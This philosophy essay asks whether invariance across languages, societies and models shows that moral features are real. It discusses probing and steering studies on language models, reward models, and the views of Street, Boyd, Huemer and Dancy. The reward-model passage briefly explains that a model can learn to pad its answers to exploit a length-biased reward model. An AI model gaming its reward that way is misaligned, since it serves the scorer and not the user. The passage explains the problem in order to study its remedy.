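The 2024 study covered seven concepts, including fairness and toxicity, in 16 languages and three families of models. Directions fitted and tested in the same language worked reasonably well. Even the smallest model scored 65 per cent in the language with the least training text, and one larger model exceeded 81 per cent in 10 of the 12 languages it had been trained on. Transfer between languages was less consistent, and tended to work only one way when one language had a lot of training text and the other had little. In a model trained mostly on English, the English directions were also rather different from those for other languages.

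A direction *v* that classifies texts well may still have no effect on the model's answers. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of *v* to the hidden state while the model runs. This is an intervention in roughly Woodward's sense, although it may also change other features that *v* encodes.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, steered models towards 12 Chinese social values, such as harmony and the rule of law. They fitted the steering directions on dilemmas that each offered an act that upheld a value and one that went against it. Directions fitted in Chinese also worked in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, making models agree more with the acts that upheld the values.

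This is some evidence that the languages share a feature, but not that the feature is the intended value. The act against the value put short-term or personal gain first, so a direction for "harmony" might simply represent unselfishness. A direction that made a model agree with anything would also raise the score. The researchers compared their method with other steering methods and with steering at randomly chosen layers, which had a weaker effect. A more relevant control would be steering with a random direction of the same length. The test should also check that agreement with the opposite act falls.

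Few studies have tested whether moral features stay the same across languages. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether a steering direction from English text works in another language. Recent studies have more often varied the kind of text within one language.

### Is the feature moral?

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions fitted on short moral stories also changed models' answers to a separate moral questionnaire. In the models where this worked, the directions also changed answers about other values in the expected way. This is better evidence of a general feature than success on more stories of the same kind would be.

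Some moral probes do much worse on new text. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tested a probe that distinguishes questions about rules from questions about consequences. On newly written items it scored 0.594, not far above chance (0.5), while keyword matching scored 0.750. The probe's direction had stayed fairly similar when the researchers left out one source of training questions at a time, so a direction can look stable without predicting well.

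Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show how easily researchers can mistake a word for a moral feature. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. In one small Llama model, 91 features distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. But the moral prompts all ended in "is morally", and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically". The researchers swapped the last words and measured the features' average activation:

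| Content of the prompt | Last word | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Another kind of norm | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | the original neutral word | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |

The features mostly responded to the word "morally", which accompanied moral content in the original prompts as reliably as grass accompanied cows. Translating the prompts into 50 languages would not have revealed this, because a good translator would have translated "morally" too.

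Liga and colleagues also studied attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They wrote pairs of phrases, some of which differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others in etiquette, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories confirmed the classification. The researchers ran a model on the worse phrase of each pair, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how far the model's verdict moved. They divided each head's effect by the sum for all heads because the total varies between pairs.

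An earlier analysis had picked out ten attention heads in each of 14 models that seemed to matter for moral judgements. These heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. In an independent set of scenarios, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. The heads therefore affect moral judgement, but they affect other evaluations about as much.

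A feature can therefore be too invariant to count as specifically moral. If researchers had compared only moral questions in several languages, they might have called these heads a universal moral mechanism. The heads appear to apply beyond morality only when we also vary the kind of norm. The models do distinguish between kinds of norm, since they favoured the annotators' category 81 to 92 per cent of the time when asked what a phrase was "a matter of", but this information had only a small effect on the verdict.

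Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used a different control, a matched set of non-moral concepts, and found a result more specific to morality. The study fitted separate probes for six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and measured the angles between their directions. The average cosine was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral concepts. The six moral directions thus share a component that the non-moral ones lack. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this component might represent emotional force instead of morality. It could also represent evaluation in general, which would fit the results on attention heads.

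### Shared parameters and shared text

Even if a direction passed all these controls and worked in every language a model can process, the languages would not be independent evidence. This is a more severe form of Galton's problem. One network processes all the languages with a limited number of parameters, so reusing a feature is often an efficient way to predict text in several of them. The training text also overlaps, because it includes translations of the same books and news stories, and because speakers of one language quote and imitate writers in another.

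Farid and colleagues argue against shared text as the explanation. They searched the training data of another model, OLMo-2-32B, for passages that matched its answers. Only about 3 per cent of the words in its English answers were copied from the passages found, and answers in each language mostly matched text in that language. They conclude that similar reasoning can emerge from different training text. But a search for matching words will find Hindi text for a Hindi answer, and cannot detect reasoning that the model learned from English and then expressed in Hindi.

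Comparing models that were each trained on a single language removes shared parameters as an explanation for agreement between languages. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, compared such models for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I …?", found the direction along which the hidden states varied most, and used it to score other acts. Scores from the different single-language models correlated at 0.86 to 0.92, about as highly as scores for different languages within one multilingual model.

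This suggests that agreement does not require shared parameters. However, Hämmerl and colleagues had first tuned all the models on translations of one English dataset. Before the tuning, a simpler way of reading the models' hidden states gave scores that mostly had little correlation with human judgements (−0.13 for the English model and 0.07 for the Czech one, but 0.70 for the Chinese one). The tuning may only have made an existing moral direction easier to find, or it may have helped to create the agreement.

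Outside ethics, *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) also reports that models trained separately on English, Chinese and French developed similar internal structures. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers moved probes for ethical theories between a Llama and a Qwen model, and the probes predicted no better than the target model's overall averages. That could mean the two models represent ethics differently. But the probes could also fail if the models represent ethics in the same way, because the hundredth number in one model's hidden state need not mean the same as the hundredth in the other's. To rule this out, researchers would first have to work out how the two sets of numbers correspond.

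A better experiment would combine several changes:

| Change | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Train a separate model on each language | Shared parameters |
| Take translations and foreign reports out of the training text | Shared text |
| Test the models before developers train them to give approved answers | A common code of conduct |
| Have native speakers write the moral questions | Shared test items |
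| Match the models' hidden states using non-moral sentences only | Agreement created by the matching |

The researcher should also make the first two changes separately. If agreement disappears when she separates the models but keeps the shared text, the shared parameters probably produced it. If it disappears only when she removes the shared text, the text is the more likely source. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), which did not study morality, shows that the second comparison is feasible on a small scale. Its models were trained on the same facts and the same balance of languages, and differed only in how much of the material appeared in both languages.

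If the agreement held across all five changes, it would probably come from something shared in what speakers of these languages write. It would then be evidence about human moral thought, with the same limits as the cross-cultural studies.

### Reward models and the choice of what to vary

Developers also use invariance to build models, especially reward models, which learn to score answers as people would. A person compares two answers, *A* and *B*, to the same question. The reward model gives them scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), and training usually treats the probability that the person prefers *A* as

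1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*))).

Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may have learned to reward length itself, in which case the language model will learn to pad its answers.

Work on causal reward models in 2025 treated length as a spurious feature and trained the reward model not to depend on it. One way to do this is to require scores to have the same distribution for long and short answers, but a reward model that does not use length can fail this requirement. Suppose 70 per cent of long answers are complete and only 40 per cent of short ones are. A reward model that gave 1 to complete answers and 0 to the rest would average 0.7 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, so it would fail. Animal shape can fail a test of matching distributions in the same way when one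 country sends in more cows.

The developer could instead train the reward model to give equal scores to two versions of the same answer, one longer than the other. She would have to choose how to lengthen the answer, because the training method doesn't specify this. The reward model learns to ignore padding if she repeats sentences, but it learns to ignore reasons if she adds reasons.

The choice is harder for moral questions. Suppose a user asks whether he may refuse to lend money to his uncle. A developer could change the country named in the question and penalise any change in the reward model's scores, treating the country as a spurious feature. Another developer might let the scores change because she thinks people in some countries owe more to their uncles, since everyone there relies on the custom. Each reward model would be invariant to what its developer considered irrelevant.

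A researcher who compares existing hospitals can discover that a feature she trusted is unstable. But when a developer imposes invariance, she has already decided which features ought to be stable. If she trains a model to give the same moral verdict in every language, a later study that finds this consistency may be measuring the effect of her decision.

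## Would a shared moral feature be evidence of a moral fact?

The evidence for shared moral features is mixed. But suppose that betraying someone who had helped you raised condemnation by the same amount in every society anthropologists studied, and in language models trained separately on each language. A moral realist might say that people everywhere had detected the same moral fact.

### The argument from gravity

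Arjovsky and colleagues describe a similar inference in physics. They write that scientists have sometimes made discoveries by finding variables in which seemingly different phenomena obeyed the same laws. Gravity is their example: one set of equations describes both a falling apple and the orbits of the planets, so "chances are that gravitation is a thing". They do not apply this to ethics, but a realist could adapt it:

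1. Some feature of acts has the same relation to moral judgement in every society studied.
2. The societies differ so much that this is unlikely to be a coincidence.
3. When a relation holds under very different conditions, the best explanation is usually that it reflects something real.
4. In this case, the best explanation is that the feature makes acts right or wrong, and that people can recognise this.
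5. So there is probably a moral fact about acts with the feature.

Newton's comparison of the apple with the moon shows why the third premise is plausible. An apple near the ground accelerates at about 9.8 metres per second per second. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the moon should accelerate towards the earth at

9.8 / 60² ≈ 0.0027 metres per second per second.

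An astronomer can also calculate the moon's acceleration from the size of its orbit and the 27.3 days it takes to go round, and the answer is again about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Someone who denied that one force acts on both objects would have to explain this match in some other way.

### Nozick on objectivity

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in his 2001 book *Invariances* that an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. A bottle's shape is objective in this sense because it stays the same when we look at the bottle from another angle, although the outline we see changes.

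Nozick applied the idea to ethics. According to a discussion of the book in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he thought that ethics serves to help people cooperate for mutual benefit, and that ethical truths have a symmetry that enables them to serve this function. The Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would have them treat us, stays the same if two people change places. The closing dialogue of the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues contains a related suggestion about fairness. A developer could treat groups of people as environments and look for a rule under which the best way to treat people with similar relevant features is the same in every group. The developer would still have to decide which features are relevant.

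Symmetry of this kind is different from agreement between cultures, because it depends on what a rule requires when the people in it are exchanged, not on who accepts the rule. If every clan believed that it alone could take what it wanted from the others, the clans would share a pattern of judgement, but none of their rules would stay the same if the clans were exchanged. The rule "Anyone strong enough may take what he wants" would stay the same, though few societies would accept it. Nozick can reject that rule because it would not help people cooperate. But the reviewer asks whether having a function gives a principle any authority, since war and slavery have functions too.

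Nozick's definition also depends on which transformations are admissible. A banknote's value, for example, is invariant when the note changes hands or moves to another town, but not when people's attitudes to it change.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines realism as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. In Nozick's terms, these truths must be invariant under changes in everyone's attitudes. Researchers can't test this by comparing societies, because they can measure only people's attitudes.

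### The target is a judgement

Cross-cultural studies of morality record what people believe. They can show that a feature is stably related to the judgement that an act is wrong, but the realist's conclusion is about whether the act *is* wrong. Newton's data, by contrast, were the motions of the apple and the moon. If he had recorded only people's beliefs about falling objects, he might have found that everyone believed heavy things fall faster, and this agreement would have been evidence about people's minds rather than about how objects fall.

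As Arjovsky and colleagues noted about image labels, a relation to human judgements will be stable if people everywhere judge in the same way. Their judgements need not be accurate. Suppose every annotator learned to recognise birds from the same field guide, and the guide confused two species. The mistaken labels would have the same relation to the pictures in every country. A zoologist could discover the mistake by testing the birds' DNA, but we have no comparable way to check a moral judgement without relying on other moral judgements.

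Agreement could still be evidence of a kind. Here are three hypotheses with invented probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Probability before the study | Chance of finding agreement if true | Probability after finding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People everywhere detect a moral fact | 25% | 80% | 44% |
| People everywhere share a disposition that detects no moral fact | 25% | 80% | 44% |
| Each society invents its own rules | 50% | 10% | 11% |

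Agreement across societies counts against local invention, so it makes the realist hypothesis more probable. But it raises the probability of the shared-disposition hypothesis just as much, so the odds between the two remain even. Adding more societies would not change those odds as long as both hypotheses predicted the same judgements, just as more green emeralds before *t* do not favour "green" over "grue". The realist's fourth premise therefore needs separate support.

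### What else every society shares

A shared disposition could come from several sources. Humans share an evolutionary history. They all face problems of cooperation, such as how to divide food or deter theft. Their cultures also have common ancestors and have borrowed from one another.

Street develops the evolutionary explanation in most detail. She lists judgements that are widespread across times and cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should return good treatment, and then considers their opposites. A creature that thought it should harm those who helped it would probably have left few descendants, and that judgement is not among our most widely held. In Street's view, people inherit simpler tendencies rather than complete moral judgements. She argues that natural selection acted on tendencies such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help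 another that has groomed it, and that these influenced the judgements people later made with language.

Street argues that this puts the realist in a dilemma. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. If the realist says instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, he is offering a scientific hypothesis, which Street calls the tracking account, and she argues that a rival account is better. On the rival account, judging that one should return favours was useful because it led people to return them, whether or not the judgement was true.

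Street gives three reasons to prefer the rival explanation. It does not need to assume any moral truths. It is clearer about how the judgement helped people survive, whereas it is unclear why recognising an independent moral truth would help, since such a truth poses no physical danger as a predator does. It also explains tendencies that many of us now think mistaken, such as caring less about outsiders.

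She also imagines that if we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill children fathered by other men, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own lives only as far as they were useful to the community.

These imaginary people are the environments missing from cross-cultural research. If moral judgement depends on both our evolved dispositions and some feature of the act, but those dispositions are the same in every human society, the feature's relation to judgement will look stable however many societies we sample. Background colour would also have passed an invariance test if the same share of cows had stood on grass in both countries. Arjovsky and colleagues include hypothetical environments among those where a relation should hold, and even mention switching off the Sun, but their method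 can learn only from environments that supply data.

Each explanation predicts that agreement would fail under a different change:

| Explanation of the agreement | What the societies share | A change that could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved dispositions | A species | A different evolutionary history |
| Problems of cooperation | A need for one another's help | People who gained nothing from cooperating |
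| Cultural descent | Ancestors and neighbours | Very long isolation |
| Detection of a moral fact | The fact and an ability to recognise it | Loss of the ability |

Anthropologists can do something about the third row by correcting for relatedness, but they can't study a human society that lacks the first two.

### Replies to Street

A realist might say that reflection can correct our inherited biases. Street answers that we can assess a moral judgement only by using other moral judgements, which selection also influenced. If she means that reflection can never improve our judgements, this seems too hasty, since we can often correct one unreliable measurement with another. But that works only if the measurements have partly independent errors, and on the first side of her dilemma the realist has given no reason to think that our moral judgements do.

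Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. If he is right, the argument against realism from Street's dilemma loses a key premise. The argument from agreement would still need positive evidence that our ancestors tracked moral facts, because showing that a hypothesis is possible does not show that it is the best explanation.

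Other realists, including David Enoch, accept that selection did not track moral truth. They suggest that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection made us value things that promote survival, so many of our values would be roughly correct even though their correctness played no part in producing them. This argument may show that realism is consistent with evolution. But it assumes the moral claim that survival is good, and cross-cultural agreement does not favour that claim over the hypothesis that people merely share a disposition to value survival.

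Pain seems to offer the realist a stronger example, since almost everyone thinks their own pain is bad. We can also change a person's attitude to it while leaving much else the same. Street mentions patients who, after certain drugs or operations, say they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. She then imagines a drug that makes a patient enjoy the sensation. If the sensation were bad whatever his attitude, he would be mistaken to want more of it, which is hard to believe. If we say instead that a sensation isn't pain unless the person dislikes it, the badness of pain depends on an attitude.

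Some realists would reply that they meant only that pain is bad independently of our *beliefs* about value, and that an immediate feeling of dislike is not such a belief. That seems reasonable, although Street would not call it realism. Universal agreement about pain in a survey would not show which of these views is right. The imagined drug at least separates the sensation from the reaction to it.

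### Boyd: could cooperation be the moral fact?

So far, I have treated the cooperative explanation as a rival to moral facts. Boyd (1988) gives a reason to question this in *How to Be a Moral Realist*. Lenman (2013) describes Boyd's essay in *Science, Ethics and Observation* as the classic manifesto of what philosophers later called Cornell realism, the view that moral properties are natural properties and that we learn about them much as we learn about the rest of nature.

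The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains an old objection from the British philosopher G. E. Moore using an arbitrary natural property *N*, such as maximising human welfare. A person can agree that something is *N* and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so Moore concluded that being good is not the same as being *N*. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* contrasts this with asking whether a bachelor is an unmarried man, which anyone who knows the words can answer.

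Cornell realists reply that a definition can be true without being obvious to people who know the word. Someone in 1700 could understand the word "water" without knowing that it referred to H₂O, which chemists discovered later. Boyd thinks that "good" similarly refers to whatever natural property regulates our use of it. He suggests that this property is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and security, and the mechanisms that tend to keep them together. For example, people who trust each other cooperate more easily, and successful cooperation gives them more reason to trust. Health likewise consists of many connected conditions and has no single observable mark.

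If Boyd is right, Curry and colleagues' explanation of their seven shared values could vindicate those values instead of debunking them. People approve of returning favours because it sustains cooperation, and on his view sustaining cooperation is part of what goodness is. The realist can also answer Street's question about why it was useful to recognise moral facts. Some moral facts are about how to live with other people, which our ancestors had reason to care about.

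Street challenges any identification of this kind by asking whether the natural property that counts as goodness would have been different if our attitudes had been. If so, the view is not realist in her sense, because changing our attitudes could change what is good. If not, the realist must explain how we know that goodness is this property and not another. Cornell realists try to explain this by making our moral judgements cohere with one another and with science. But selection influenced those judgements, so the dilemma applies to them too.

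The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem with a story about Moral Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where people use "good" much as we do, to praise acts and decide what to do, but a different natural property regulates their use of the word. If their word "water" referred to some other liquid, we would say it had a different meaning from ours. But when they call an act good and we call it bad, we seem to disagree. If "good" referred to whatever property regulated each community's use of the word, neither side would be mistaken and the disagreement would be only apparent.

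Street's lion-like people illustrate the difficulty. Suppose they use "right" for a stable cluster of practices that aids reproduction and includes killing other men's children. Boyd could say that they use the word for a different property, or that their practices do not satisfy human needs and so are not good. The second answer lets us condemn the practices, as most of us want to, but it assumes that human needs also determine what is good for these people. Agreement across human cultures can't support that assumption.

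Boyd's view does show, however, that finding that a value helps people cooperate is not enough to make the value an illusion, just as finding that water is made of molecules does not show that there is no water. His view leaves open whether the property that explains our judgements is one that everyone has reason to promote, whatever their attitudes.

### Huemer: convergence over time

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) relies on convergence rather than agreement that has always existed, because an evolutionary history that all societies have always shared does little to explain why their values change. He argues that societies have moved towards liberal values, meaning the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion.

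Huemer points out that the murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and that every country has made slavery illegal. He adds that by modern standards there were no genuine democracies in 1800, and now about half of all countries are democracies. He compares these changes with science, where early societies had very different theories of disease and the origin of the earth, and later came to agree.

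He thinks evolutionary debunkers have three options, none of them good. If liberal values were always useful for reproduction, it is strange that they became common so recently. If they were never useful, evolution can explain the illiberal values of the past but not the liberal ones that replaced them, which supports the realist's case. And if they became useful only recently, the change was too fast for natural selection. For example, nobody thinks racial segregation laws in the United States ended in the 1960s because racists had started having fewer children.

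Huemer proposes that some people in each generation see moral truths slightly more clearly than their contemporaries, and gradually persuade them. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but would not tolerate atheists. Later reformers could start from the toleration he had helped to establish and go further.

Street's argument as set out above does not defeat Huemer's, because she allows that culture and reflection also shape our judgements. But Huemer must still show that moral truth explains the trend better than other changes that affected many societies in the same centuries, such as the spread of industry, trade, education and fast communication. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argued in 2010 that people had recognised moral objections to slavery long before abolition succeeded, and that the campaigns against it needed a workable alternative,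 which wage labour provided.

Huemer considers an explanation of this kind, that people become liberal when they are prosperous and secure. He replies that past aristocrats were prosperous and secure but not at all liberal. This is a good objection to a theory about individual wealth, but it is weaker against the suggestion that whole economies came to depend on wage labour or on trade with foreigners.

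Huemer also thinks it would be a great coincidence if unrelated causes had changed attitudes to slavery, war, torture and women's suffrage in the same direction. But the causes may have been related. Campaigners borrowed arguments from one another, and governments negotiated common declarations, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. People also dislike being caught in an inconsistency. Someone who accepts that men have a right to vote, and can't name a relevant difference between men and women, is under pressure to extend the right to women. Huemer can fairly ask why people stopped regarding sex as a relevant difference. An antirealist might answer that women who entered the debate made the old reasons for excluding them harder to defend.

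Huemer explains the abolition of slavery without claiming that moral facts cause anything. He argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, that slavery is unjust, and that people therefore probably came to believe it unjust and abolished it. We can replace the first two claims with "moral beliefs tend to become more liberal, and liberals condemn slavery" and still predict abolition. The two versions differ over why beliefs became more liberal, and Huemer's answer depends on a general human ability to know some truths by reason, as in mathematics.

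To show that moral beliefs have become more accurate, we have to compare past beliefs with the truth, which we judge by our present beliefs. If the world had converged on military honour and conquest, people might have called that moral progress too. A geologist who doubts an estimate of the earth's age can check it by dating rocks with different radioactive elements. Huemer can point out that liberal values fit together well and often oppose the biases we would expect from our genes and cultures. This gives us some reason to trust them more than the values they replaced, but it is much weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be.

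### Intervening on moral properties

Perhaps we could set judgements aside and ask whether moral properties have effects. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that we do not need moral facts to explain observations. If you see children set fire to a cat and judge it wrong, your psychology and upbringing explain the judgement whether or not the act is wrong. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts often do seem to explain what happens. For example, Hitler's depravity helps explain his actions, because he would not have done what he did if he had not been depraved.

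Sturgeon's reply resembles Woodward's view that an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if something else had changed. But to test whether the injustice of slavery caused revolts, Woodward's definition requires an intervention that affects revolts only through the injustice. We can't make slavery just while leaving the beatings, forced labour and sale of children as they were, and if we change those, we change things that could cause revolts by themselves.

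Michael Baumgartner raised this difficulty in 2009 for mental states, assuming that we can't change a person's mental state without changing her brain. Woodward replied that an intervention on a property may also change the facts that make it up. We can't heat a gas without changing the motion of its molecules, but heating it in a rigid container still raises its pressure. The same reply would allow injustice to be a cause even though we can change it only by changing how people are treated.

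Injustice may still be a poor causal variable. The pressure of an ideal gas in a rigid container depends on its temperature, however the individual molecules are moving. Suppose that shortening every slave's working day would reduce injustice by as much as freeing a few slaves by lottery. The two reforms might still have quite different effects on revolts, in which case injustice would be more like total cholesterol than temperature. A realist could answer that many kinds of injustice make people resent and resist those responsible. Woodward accepts relations that hold only within limits, so even this rough tendency could be explanatory.

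An antirealist can agree that the beatings happened and led to revolts, and she may call them unjust. She disagrees with the realist about whether they would have been unjust whatever anyone thought. To test that by intervention, we would have to change whether the beatings were wrong while keeping the beatings and everyone's attitudes the same. Most realists think this is impossible, and Woodward holds that an intervention requires a coherent idea of the change.

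### Which sense of "real"?

The first section distinguished three things we might mean by saying that a feature tracks something real. It might predict reliably in new conditions, correspond to a cause or mechanism, or correspond to a fact that does not depend on anyone's opinion. The arguments differ in how far they would take us if they succeeded:

| Argument | Strongest sense it would reach | What it needs |
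|---|---|---|
| Agreement across societies | Reliable prediction of judgements | New societies that resemble the sample in relevant ways |
| Nozick's symmetry | A fact independent of opinion | Invariance under changes in everyone's attitudes |
| Street's evolutionary explanation | A cause of judgement, without a moral fact | A roughly correct account of how our values evolved |
| Boyd's property cluster | A mechanism, and possibly an independent fact | A reason why this cluster is goodness whatever our attitudes |
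| Huemer's convergence | A fact independent of opinion | Evidence that moral beliefs have become more accurate |
| Interventions on moral properties | A cause | Effects that do not vary too much with how we change the property |

Data from judges who lacked the things all human societies share could help a realist reach the third sense. Suppose we met intelligent beings with a different evolutionary history, who had never been in contact with us and had little to gain from cooperating. If they also condemned betrayal, shared species, ancestry and problems would not explain the agreement, and the hypothesis that both groups had detected a moral fact would become much more serious. Present language models can't stand in for such beings because the models learned from what people wrote.

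## Must a real moral feature be invariant?

Even if agreement between societies does little to show that a moral feature is real, disagreement might show that a feature is spurious. Researchers stop trusting background colour when its link to the animal's name changes from one country to another. They could likewise distrust a moral feature that counted in favour of an act in one place and against it in another. But the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that good moral reasons often change in this way.

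### Reasons that change sides

Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, which in its strongest form is the claim that there are no defensible moral principles. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he distinguishes absolute from contributory principles. An absolute principle against breaking promises implies that every broken promise is wrong overall. A contributory principle implies only that breaking a promise always counts against an act, which may still be right for other reasons. W. D. Ross drew up a famous list of contributory principles in 1930. A moral feature that always made the same difference to an act would give us a contributory principle, and Dancy rejects both kinds.

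His argument rests on the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Reasons for action can reverse too. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against an intrusive law, it can be a reason to do it.

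Dancy sees no reason why moral reasons should work differently. It is usually considerate to wipe the sweat from a man's brow, and that is a reason to do it. But if the man is sweating because he is torturing someone, Dancy thinks we have no such reason, not even one that the victim's pain outweighs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), holism is the view that any reason could count differently in another case, even if a few never actually do. So a particularist can accept that some feature is invariant across every society anthropologists have studied, but he denies that morality depends on there being such features.

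### Pleasure and cruelty

Suppose we want to know whether enjoying an act makes it morally better. It often seems to, but a guard who enjoys beating a prisoner seems worse than one who does it reluctantly. Here are four acts with invented scores for how good they are:

| Act | Score without enjoyment | Score with enjoyment | Difference | Enjoying someone's suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking for a neighbour | 2 | 3 | +1 | No |
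| Watching a football match | 0 | 1 | +1 | No |
| Watching a public flogging | −1 | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| Beating a prisoner | −3 | −4 | −1 | Yes |

Enjoyment might add 1 to an act's score when the pleasure is harmless and subtract 1 when it is cruel. In a town where 90 per cent of pleasures are harmless and 10 per cent are cruel, enjoyment then raises the score by an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In a town where 40 per cent are cruel, the average is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A strict invariance test rejects pleasure because these averages differ. Anthropologists usually run a weaker test, which checks only whether the average effect has the same direction in each town. Pleasure passes that test here, even though enjoyment makes some acts worse in both towns.

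Pleasure and the grass in the cow photographs fail the strict test for different reasons. Grass never affects what the animal is, while pleasure changes the score in every row of the table, raising it in some contexts and lowering it in others. A researcher who compares only town averages cannot tell these two situations apart. She needs pairs of acts that differ only in whether the person enjoys them, and even then she can measure only how people judge the acts.

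She can restore invariance by adding an interaction. Let *P* be 1 if the person enjoys the act and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be −1 if what he enjoys is someone's suffering and +1 if it isn't. Then enjoyment changes the score by *P* × *S* in all four rows, whatever the mix of pleasures in a town. Generalists, who believe that morality depends on principles, have long made repairs of this kind. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give the example of a theory on which goodness is non-malicious pleasure. They also read Kant as holding that the happiness an act would bring someone counts in its favour only if that happiness is consistent with the moral law. Both theories allow a reason to vary with context, but only according to a fixed rule, so holism alone does not refute principles.

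The repair makes the feature more complicated, and more repairs may be needed. A chess player who enjoys her friend's groans as he loses is enjoying someone's suffering, but her pleasure seems harmless because he chose to play. To cover her case, we would have to make *S* depend on consent. If ten yes-or-no circumstances could each affect whether pleasure counts for or against an act, there would be 1,024 combinations to check, and most would rarely appear in any record of moral judgements.

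Adding interactions can also make a feature pass the invariance test when it should not. A researcher could make background colour pass by giving green a different weight in each country, but she would not know what weight to give it in a new country. *P* × *S* is better because she can find out what people in a new town enjoy before she knows how anyone judges it. But it has the same form as *R* = *C* × *E*, the product that represented "grue", so it may fit the known cases and still fail in the next one.

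### Reasons and enabling conditions

Dancy has a different objection to repairs like this. Suppose we think that promising to do something gives you a reason to do it, but then find that it doesn't if the act is immoral or someone forced you to promise. A generalist can say that the real reason was that you promised, that the act is not immoral and that nobody forced you. But the fact that nobody forced you to promise to water my plants doesn't count in favour of watering them. Dancy calls it an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count. In his view, the three facts together guarantee that you have a reason, but the reason is only that you promised.

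This seems right about what we ordinarily call a reason. Similarly, we say that a match caused a fire and treat the oxygen as a background condition. But predicting fires requires knowing about the oxygen too. If a finite list of conditions determines when a promise counts, a researcher can apply the promise and those conditions together to new cases, whether or not she calls the combination a reason. Dancy therefore also needs to claim that no such list exists.

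Other generalists concede that most reasons vary but say that these derive from a few invariant ones. Dancy describes a father whose son expects to see him in London. The son's expectation is sometimes a reason to make the trip and sometimes not. A follower of Ross would say that it is a reason only when it comes from something invariant, such as a promise. Roger Crisp suggests that the invariant reasons are virtues, such as honesty and generosity. Dancy uses the example of wiping a torturer's brow to argue that even being considerate can fail to count in an act's favour.

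Selim Berker objected in 2007 that particularists may lack a clear idea of what a reason is. The scores in the table assume that we can add up the contributions of different features, but Berker argues that particularists must deny that any finite formula, additive or not, takes us from the reasons in a case to the verdict. It is then unclear what it means to say that a fact "counts in favour" of an act, since we can't say what difference it makes to the verdict.

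### How could anyone learn the word "right"?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern in the cases a moral word applies to, because people can learn moral words. They begin with someone who breaks a promise, which we judge wrong. We learn that he had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. Our judgement depends on the facts of the case, but it can change each time we learn another fact.

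The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument. It starts from supervenience, the widely accepted claim that there can't be a moral difference without some natural difference. If an act is right, then any act in a situation exactly like it in every natural respect is also right. We could in theory write out the complete natural description of every possible right act and join the descriptions with "or". An act would then be right if it fitted any one of them.

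Both sides agree that this endless sentence is not a moral principle, because most of its detail is irrelevant and it explains nothing. Supervenience doesn't guarantee that the descriptions have any more in common than the items listed in "list-grue", the contrived predicate that named 999 particular emeralds.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith then ask how a child could learn to use "right". She hears it applied to a limited number of acts and applies it to new ones, usually as other people do. She can't have memorised an endless list. They conclude that right acts must share a feature she has noticed, and that a statement connecting this feature with rightness would be a moral principle.

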